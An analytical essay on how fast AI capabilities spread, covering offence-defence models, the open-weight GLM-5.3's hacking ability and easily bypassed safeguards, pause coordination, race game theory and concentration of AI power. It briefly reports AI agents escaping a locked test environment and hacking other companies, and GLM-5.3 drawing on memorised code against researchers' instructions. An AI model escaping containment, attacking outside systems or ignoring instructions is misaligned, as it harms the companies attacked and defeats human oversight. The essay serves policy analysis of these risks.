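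Police can still go after an attacker who runs his own model, since he needs servers to attack from. Lawfare describes how Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in 2024, took down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, a network that spread malware disguised as software updates. Dutch police cleaned 14,971 websites that the network had used. Many of the criminal services that Endgame has hit have since recovered, some quickly.

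### Attackers, defenders and the cost of a fix

Defenders also get a new capability when it spreads. The offence-defence balance describes whether the capability helps them or attackers more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses this idea to examine whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. Publication helps attackers if they can apply the knowledge and would not have found it themselves. It helps defenders if they can also apply it, a fix exists, and the fix can reach everyone exposed.

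In computer security, disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, because the manufacturer can then fix it and send the update to every machine. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that people in AI had adopted this conclusion without checking that their own field was similar. No update can stop people from believing a cloned voice on the telephone, for example. Open weights also differ from a published paper because people can run them without understanding them. More attackers can therefore apply the knowledge, but so can more defenders, such as a hospital's overworked IT staff.

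The balance between attack and defence can also shift as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled invasions and cyberattacks and found that, in both, growth in investment favours the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. When armies are small, an invader can find an unguarded stretch of border, but a large enough defending army can guard all of it.

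A toy version for software shows why. A program has ten flaws. Attacker and defender each search for them, and each finds any given flaw with probability *q*. The attacker gets in if he finds at least one that the defender has missed, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (*q*) | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
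| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

If AI improves attackers' and defenders' ability to find software vulnerabilities at the same rate, software security gets worse before it gets better. There may be a few bad years before software becomes far safer.

The table assumes that both sides have equally good tools, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. If attackers find half the flaws while defenders find only a tenth, the attacker gets in 99.7% of the time. If those rates are reversed, the figure drops to 40%. Saxe's policy advice also rests on a judgement about how the two sides compare. He complained that the United States had cut defenders off from Mythos just as open-weight models were reaching attackers, even though defenders had been much quicker to fix flaws found by frontier models than attackers had been to exploit new ones. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that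 Z.ai made a similar case for releasing GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

The toy model also overstates how well defenders are protected, because it treats every flaw they find as closed. In practice, the owner of each machine has to install the patch. In the last row, where both sides find 99% of flaws, an owner who installs only four patches in five raises the attacker's chance of getting into that machine from 9% to about 90%. Some of the criminals Anthropic described raced to exploit flaws that manufacturers had already patched, before owners had updated their machines. So a fast patch is of limited use to a small town council that updates its computers twice a year.

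CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, looked across the whole of cybersecurity and found many different answers to whether AI will help offence or defence. It has also said that AI's effects may show up early in cybersecurity because hacking takes place entirely on computers, so a model in training can try an attack, learn at once whether it worked, and try again. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 this way, letting it practise in controlled environments.

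Biology has no such quick loop, and its defences take longer to build. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. The first vaccines to pass large trials won approval in Western countries that December, a record, and much of the world waited far longer for a dose. Knowing exactly how a pathogen defeats the immune system does not give defenders a quick fix like a software patch. In biology, the risk may not fall after its peak as it does in the table, or at least not within the few months that current lags allow, unless defenders have stockpiled masks, built up early detection and prepared vaccine factories beforehand.

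Attackers in biology are slow as well. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and they cannot test an idea thousands of times overnight. AI can help with some of this by coaching novices, which is why models' answers to biological questions get so much attention. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI checked only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were right, so the detailed answers may have been wrong.

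### How capable GLM-5.3 is

The best evidence from 2026 on a dangerous skill reaching the public concerns hacking, and most of it concerns GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released in August after a two-week delay. Epoch AI explains that an attacker must find a flaw and then design an *exploit*, which is code that uses the flaw, for instance to run commands of the attacker's choosing. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. But Baptista and Chen noted that it lagged Mythos 5 in turning flaws into working attacks.

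Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had been much weaker. In July CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. For each flaw, a model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the fix, and earns points for each further degree of control its exploit achieves. GLM-5.2 got 21% of the available points, against 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

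Anthropic's assessment of 29 September found that GLM-5.3 had almost closed the gap with Mythos Preview. In 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit 50 times (12%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (14%), according to Blanco's (2026) summary in *GLM-5.3*. Chance alone could easily produce a difference this small. An attacker can also try more than once. By the same formula as before, five independent attempts would give GLM-5.3 a 48% chance of success, though the true figure is probably lower because the model will fail on some flaws every time.

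Fasano and colleagues, who carried out the assessment, also tested how well GLM-5.3 resists misuse. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit.

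Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that Anthropic's customers pay for. If governments restrict open-weight models, or companies become afraid to use them, Anthropic would gain. OpenAI would gain too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The comparison of safeguards deserves particular caution because Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's.

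However, testers with no model to sell reached similar conclusions about capability. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI is part of the US government, which regards China as a rival, so it is not fully independent. Japan has less at stake in that rivalry, and its AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to develop exploits at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

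The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen scenarios, based on real incidents, in which an attacker must choose a route through a simulated network, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This suggests that the open model became capable of such attacks about eight months after closed ones did. Three out of thirteen is a modest score, however, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading systems.

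A separate experiment by Irregular casts some doubt on how to read tests of this kind. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what was changed. Memory would help little with an undiscovered flaw, because the version the model remembers usually contains the flaw too. Scores on planted flaws may therefore overstate what a model can do for an attacker. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory in the same way, so the comparison between open and closed models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. The finding doesn't automatically apply to the scenarios or to Anthropic's exploit counts, which measure different skills.

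The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers told it not to. This might reassure defenders slightly, since a tool that doesn't follow instructions is also harder for attackers to use, but it is a bad sign for the many ordinary firms that have adopted the model.

### The record since the release

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long argued for open models, looked for serious attacks linked to GLM-5.3 in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, an essay of 6 October 2026. Blanco reports that Lambert found little public evidence of them more than a month after the weights came out, and took this to weaken the case for banning open models. One might have expected such attacks if GLM-5.3 is roughly as good at building exploits as a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release in April.

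Other observers had been making similar points since the summer. After the release of GLM-5.2, hackers discussed it on Russian-language forums, but a researcher told Axios, for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), that the AI-made exploits then appearing in real attacks were not that good yet. A reader who commented on Saxe's essay was surprised that criminals had not flocked to DeepSeek's V4 models, and guessed that this was because big models are still hard to set up privately and the companies that host them monitor their customers. If so, some monitoring remains, but hosting companies do it instead of developers, at least until the black market Saxe describes appears.

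Lambert's observation is evidence against the danger, but five or six weeks without a publicly attributed attack should change estimates only slightly. Suppose that if GLM-5.3 is as dangerous as Anthropic fears, there was a 50% chance of a serious attack in the first five weeks. Suppose also that investigators had a 20% chance of tracing such an attack to this model and announcing it, since a finished exploit doesn't show which system wrote it. Even if the model is that dangerous, there was then a 90% chance that no such announcement would come in those five weeks. Someone who started at 50% should now put the probability of that danger at about 47%. On the same assumptions, a full year without an announcement would lower it to 26%, which would be a serious argument against the danger. These numbers are debatable, and someone who thinks investigators can usually identify the model should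 give the lack of announcements more weight.

Counting published incidents would make closed models look more dangerous than open ones. Anthropic's threat report contains dozens of details about crimes committed with Claude. Nothing comparable exists for GLM-5.3, partly because Anthropic keeps logs and Z.ai has none for the copies that other people run. Even with logs, publication is slow. Some of the operations in Anthropic's September report date from the previous December. With a similar delay, crimes committed in the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release would not become public until the spring of 2027.

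## Does fast diffusion make coordinated safety harder?

One developer can ruin a safety agreement that all the others want to keep. Every company near the frontier might want to pause for six months while researchers learn how to control the next generation of AI. But if one company carries on, the others lose ground and the dangerous system gets built anyway. Each company knows this, so each hesitates to pause. Faster diffusion brings more developers near the frontier, so more parties have to agree. It also shortens the leaders' head start, which leaves them less time for safety.

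### More parties to persuade

Suppose a pause or shared standard works only if all *n* developers near the frontier join, and each agrees independently with probability *a*. The chance that all agree is *a*^*n*. If *a* is 0.9, this chance is 73% with three developers, 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. For a 50% chance that all agree, each developer must be 79% likely to agree if there are three and 98% likely if there are thirty.

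Real developers do not decide independently. Suppose that half the time a recent scare makes each developer 99% likely to agree, and that otherwise each is only 81% likely. The average is still 90%, but ten developers all agree 51% of the time and thirty do so 37% of the time. Developers also differ, and one reluctant developer can lower the chance of agreement more than several additional willing ones. If they decide independently, four developers at 90% and a fifth at 20% all agree only 13% of the time, which is less often than ten developers at 90%.

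Who has to join a pause depends on how long it lasts. A developer that is six months behind and keeps working at the same pace reaches the paused frontier after six months. A six-week pause therefore needs agreement from the few developers within six weeks of the lead, while a one-year pause needs everyone less than a year behind. Going by AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability, a one-year pause would need the Chinese makers of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as well as the American leaders. Followers that rely on distillation might take longer to catch up, because a paused leader would give them no new models to imitate.

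The longer a halt lasts, the more developers can reach the frontier, and each of them must either consent to the halt or be policed. Under the hypothetical costs used earlier, a developer with $100 million would catch up with a frozen frontier in about two years, and one with $10 million in a little over four. Governments could slow this by also restricting research into cheaper training, but then the agreement would have to cover universities and chip designers.

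### A lead as slack

A developer can also use its lead to do safety work without being overtaken. With a one-year lead, it can do the six months of extra safety work in Bostrom's example and still be first, but with a three-month lead it would be overtaken unless its rival did the same work.

Anthropic's recent decisions give a rough idea of how much caution competition allows. In November 2026 the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s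 ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The gap between the wait Anthropic adopted alone and the one Amodei wants for everyone suggests that competition limits caution, though he may have other reasons for wanting a longer wait in law.

OpenAI also gave up some time in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So companies with close rivals do sometimes stop for days or weeks.

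How much a longer lag would help depends on how long safety work takes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would need many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long" and that the world probably needs an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Lifland quotes Amodei, who thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Stretching a six-month lead to twelve months would barely matter if Lifland is right about the years, but it would decide whether a leader could do the necessary work alone if that work took eight months.

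### The case for keeping the number small

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that proliferation raises the risk of losing control of AI as well as the risk of misuse. A model that is useless to a terrorist can still be dangerous to spread if it can help with AI research, because it lets more actors work at the frontier. A pause is harder to arrange when more actors are involved. Theft of model weights has the same effect, so they count strong security around the weights among the measures that reduce risk.

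Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could later use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier development that might last for decades. They compare this plan with three alternatives: a US National Project, in which the government races to control AI development worldwide; a Light-Touch world much like the present one; and a standoff in which states restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage.

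| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own judgements and do not come from a model. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both the National Project, which limits proliferation, and the Light-Touch world, which does not. They expect the National Project to bring more danger of war and of lock-in, where the world gets stuck with something bad, such as a stable global dictatorship. In their view, having fewer developers makes a halt easier to arrange, but it does not make the world safer if those developers have no intention of stopping.

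Barnett and Scher also start from the belief that extinction is the default outcome of building AI much smarter than people. A reader who puts that risk at one in a thousand would see little benefit in a Halt and might worry more about its abuse. Barnett and Scher concede that governments could use an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, though they think careful design and multilateral enforcement would reduce the danger.

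### The case for rivals who are close together

The opposite argument is that slow diffusion makes agreement harder because it leaves the parties unequal. A leader far ahead expects to win and has little reason to bargain, while a laggard expects a freeze to keep it in second place permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up.

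A game-theoretic model supports half of this argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two states that could develop artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. Each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of developing it first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system and ruins both countries. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* measures the winner's advantage. The model also includes *C*, the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale, and *σ*, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system and who would do so first.

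Suppose that the rival is pausing. A state does best to pause too if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *Q* − 1

where *Q* is the chance that the rival wins when both pause. The likelier a state is to lose a careful contest, the more it gains by cheating, so the higher *C* must be to hold it back. Take the case that Roussel and colleagues call "informed enemies", in which the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and there is little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1). Their formulas then give these thresholds for *C*:

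| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both states race if *C* is below | A joint pause can hold from | A joint pause is the only stable outcome from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

When the two states are level, each will keep to a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. As the gap widens, this threshold rises to 3.6 because the laggard becomes less willing to pause. The leader in the bottom row would pause alongside its rival at any value of *C*, since it expects to win the careful contest. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, it pauses even though the laggard keeps racing. The laggard therefore behaves as the argument predicts, but the leader becomes more willing to hold back, contrary to the argument.

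Near-equality also creates a coordination problem. In the top row, any *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 leaves two stable outcomes, one where both states pause and one where both race. Both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Whether they pause depends on trust and on how well each can check that the other is pausing.

The model leaves out much of what makes real bargaining hard. Its two players move once and can only race or pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is possible. The leading state in the model also cannot use its advantage to stop the rival by force, as the National Project would. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective cost that is the same for both states, though they acknowledge that governments act on what they believe.

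The result depends far more on the perceived risk of racing than on the gap. The model assumes that a racer gains speed exactly in proportion to the safety it gives up, so a state that thinks racing is nearly safe must also think it brings almost no advantage. But many people who favour racing believe it is both fast and fairly safe. If a government thinks racing brings the same speed as before but carries only a 1% risk, the bar for a joint pause at parity rises from 1.6 to about 38.

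A smaller prize helps too. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the winner has promised to share the benefits, the bar at parity drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising and a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and surveys, including one in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Those surveys are weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership would weigh the same risk.

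### Pacing the Frontier

Companies and their staff tried several times to reach agreement in the second half of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later more than a thousand employees of frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

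The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August, and noted that Anthropic had not signed an earlier letter defending open-weight models. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge is useful if the companies, like the two equal states, are each willing to pause if the others will, but not if some of them would rather race whatever the others do.

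Meta was one such company. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the petition on the day of its release, although his chief scientist had signed it, Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported. The Chinese outlet also described sceptics who suspected leading companies of trying to rewrite the rules because they were falling behind. The signatories Willison counted were individuals, who cannot commit their employers, though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) named six of the employers represented, five American and one based in London. The twenty names at the top of the statement's website include nobody from a Chinese developer.

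Agreement in principle then spread quickly among the Americans. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower capability gains, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Four competitors changed position on the same day, so their decisions were clearly not independent, and a simple *a*^*n* would have understated their chance of agreeing. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping to one.

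### The White House Accord

The next agreement came on 29 September, when several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

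Meta's participation in the Accord suggests that a company opposed to pacing will still accept auditors. Little in the commitments would slow a company down, which probably explains why rivals could agree on them so soon. It also makes the Accord a weak test of whether many parties can agree on something that requires sacrifice. All six companies are American. Neither Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo, nor any Chinese developer has joined.

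### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a more demanding proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants the same rules for all developers so that careful ones do not fall behind.

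The proposed yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested it a week earlier and published the company's scores. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not set the first limit, appoint anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty.

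Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve for *loss*, the logarithm of perplexity. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it measures a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text. It ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and feedback at tasks such as writing code. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, and a company could build a much stronger system while staying under it. Developers could also game the limit easily, and it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

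In the exchange, two close rivals shared figures that laboratories rarely publish, which is a practical step towards checking each other. However, both belong to the same small American group.

### The developers outside

Z.ai, DeepSeek and the other Chinese open-weight developers are not among the signatories shown first on the July statement's website, or among the six companies in the Accord. The September push for a slower pace seems to have met hostility in China, judging by the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, in which China calls it a "Cold War tactic". In the West, Leavy (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a slowdown would help Beijing.

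Both reactions make sense in the model. China's developers are the laggards, so a freeze at present levels would lock in their disadvantage, while a slowdown by American companies alone would let them catch up. An agreed limit of the kind Altman and Brockman propose would be better for laggards than a freeze, because Chinese developers could sign and lose nothing until they reached the limit, by which time the leaders waiting there would have lost their advantage. Z.ai would gain more from this than from anything in the Accord, but it would be harder to get Washington to agree.

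Outsiders could also partly check it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure its perplexity, but reinforcement learning changes the score, so a fair comparison would require the developer to release the version from before that training. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the developer's word unless auditors are given access.

If Chinese developers refused to accept a limit, American companies could hold to it only for about as long as their lead lasts, which recent estimates put at months. If a Chinese developer then crossed the limit and published the weights, every company that had stopped could download the stronger model and would have little reason to keep to the limit.

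## Does spreading capabilities actually reduce concentration?

When a developer publishes a strong model's weights, the largest companies can download them as easily as anyone else, and they have far more chips to run the model on. Faster diffusion therefore doesn't necessarily weaken whoever is strongest. An old capability can reach thousands of new users while the leader moves on to a better one, which makes misuse more likely and leaves the leader as powerful as before. The trade-off argument leaves out this possibility because it relies on the assumption that both risks depend on the same diffusion lag.

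### Why cheaper training helps the leader too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how AI capabilities can spread even if nobody publishes or steals a model, because training costs fall. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Researchers meanwhile found ways to train models with less computation, and in image recognition the amount needed halved every nine months. Training a program to correctly label 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

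Pilz and colleagues combine both trends in one formula. If a developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training, the performance of the resulting model is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time, with two results. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys higher performance each year, which benefits the richest developer too.

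Suppose again that training becomes three times as efficient every year, and that one developer spends $10 million a year and another $1 billion. Ability X, perhaps breaking into a hospital's network, would cost $1 billion to build at today's efficiency. Ability Y, perhaps breaking into a national power grid, would cost $50 billion. The table shows what each developer's spending would be worth at today's efficiency.

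| Year | Value of small developer's spending | Value of large developer's spending | Who can build X | Who can build Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $1 billion | Large | Nobody |
| 2 | $90 million | $9 billion | Large | Nobody |
| 4 | $810 million | $81 billion | Large | Large |
| 5 | $2.4 billion | $243 billion | Both | Large |
| 8 | $66 billion | $6.6 trillion | Both | Both |

The small developer can build X after about 4.2 years. By then the large developer has been able to build Y for more than seven months. Hospitals face a new attacker, but the gap between the two developers is still a hundredfold in spending and 4.2 years in time. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes the same pattern, in which a smaller company reaches one dangerous capability when the leader already has a worse one.

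### What can widen or close the gap

The example assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better methods, and developers have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues start from the same simplifications and then relax them.

In practice the leaders' budgets have grown fastest. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the large developer in the example doubled its spending every year, the small one would wait 7.3 years for an ability that the large one first built in year five. Leaders also keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4.

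Open release and theft have the opposite effect, which is partly why real followers trail by months. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best public closed model when its weights came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about half as far behind in November 2026. The lag has varied but not disappeared. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on his scale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

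One calculation suggests that followers may catch up with the leader. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in about eleven months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, calls the calculation simplified and notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. Still, the formula doesn't guarantee that the leader stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues present their curves as conceptual and make no claim about how steep they are.

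The gap can also close because better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by improving them. If abilities beyond what $10 billion buys at today's efficiency were of no use in the example, the large developer would reach that ceiling after 2.1 years and the small one after 6.3. They would be equals from then on, so spreading the capability would reduce concentration.

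Even after AI capabilities spread, the leader may keep power that it gained earlier. Pilz and colleagues mention companies that build AI into products customers already depend on, as Google did with its search engine and office software. They also note that a tiny advantage can decide a zero-sum contest, such as high-speed trading or a lawsuit. Military and political struggles look similar, so a leader in those fields could benefit from a small lead long after everyone has good AI.

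### What the leader can do with the warning

Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch the biggest spenders most closely, because dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in those companies' models. A developer that finds a dangerous capability has what they call a *critical period*, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. They propose that the developer test its models thoroughly and share its findings with governments, which could then prepare defences or control other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Publishing the model's weights would end the critical period at once.

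The leader can also help with defence. A stronger model can find software flaws before weaker ones exploit them, and a company with more chips can run more copies of its model. Pilz and colleagues expect this defence to work best against individuals, who are furthest from the frontier, and less well against authoritarian states or large companies. It may fail in biology, where even a superior model might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker one designed.

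The leading developer may also not be the first to encounter some dangers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar specialised tools could help someone develop a bioweapon. A developer may also not notice what its own model can do until the public has it.

If society's best protection against old dangerous models is one company's newer model, that company gains influence over everyone it protects. A policy that closed the gap between the newer model and the older ones would weaken both that influence and the protection.

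### Three things that can be concentrated

People who disagree about whether AI is becoming concentrated may mean different things by "concentrated". *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Barnett, 2024) separates three meanings.

- Development is concentrated if a few organisations build the most advanced models.
- Service provision is concentrated if a few organisations run the models that everyone uses. A handful of developers could license their models to many independent hosts, so this can differ from the concentration of development.
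- Control is concentrated if a few people decide what AI systems actually do. At one extreme, every important system obeys a single president, and at the other, billions of users give their own instructions.

In 2024 Barnett saw clear signs that AI development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that provision was too, but control still looked widely shared. He cared about control especially because of the fear that powerful AI systems might merge into one agent with harmful goals. That is less likely if many people direct different systems towards different ends, even if the same few companies built them.

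*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates concentration in development, provision and control. A reader objected that control depends on the other two, because whoever dominates development or provision can cut off users' access once AI starts improving very fast. Barnett replied that people already control computers they rent. Amazon owns its servers, but it needs customers' money and can't use all the machines itself, so it lets customers run what they like. He added that contracts and laws could protect AI users as they protect people with bank accounts. He conceded that observers could misjudge who was really in control, and that a government could nationalise AI.

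The events of June 2026 support the objection. Anthropic's customers decided what its models did until the US government took the models away with one letter. The law did not protect them, since the government was using a legal power. The commercial part of Barnett's reply depends on how badly a company needs its customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 roughly equally between serving users and its own research and training. If automated research became worth more than subscriptions, a developer could give a larger share of its computing power to its own work, which is most likely to happen in the fast takeoff the objector had in mind.

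The objector's further claim, that control must be widely shared if development and provision are, is too strong. One government could send the same order to ten independent developers and a hundred hosts in its country.

### What open weights change

Open weights clearly reduce concentration among the companies that provide AI services, since any company with enough chips can host the model. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many hosts, gives some idea of the effect. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of all AI use, but its customers can change hosts without changing models.

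Spreading capabilities also shifts control, though less for people without good hardware. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single server was ten points below the top score on a general index of ability, and the best one for a single graphics chip was 23 points below. People who want to use a stronger open model usually have to rent someone else's machines. Developers in Mozilla's survey mentioned high computing costs more often than any other problem.

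Users of an open model also inherit its developer's choices. The developer picks the training data and decides which requests the model should refuse, as *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) emphasises. If thousands of companies adopt the same free model, they may therefore end the dominance of one host while increasing the influence of one developer.

Development is the hardest of the three to disperse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights lower barriers to entry and counter the concentration of capability in a few rich companies. The evidence for this is good among open models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of the market before late 2022. Their share then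 fell sharply, while developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% of downloads to more than half. New intermediaries also emerged, who compress and adapt other developers' models.

The lead in model downloads may be passing to China. Among models created in the year to August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. Longpre and colleagues think downloads may be starting to consolidate again around DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. But a download of a small image classifier counts the same as a download of a powerful chatbot, so download shares are weak evidence of who can build the next frontier model.

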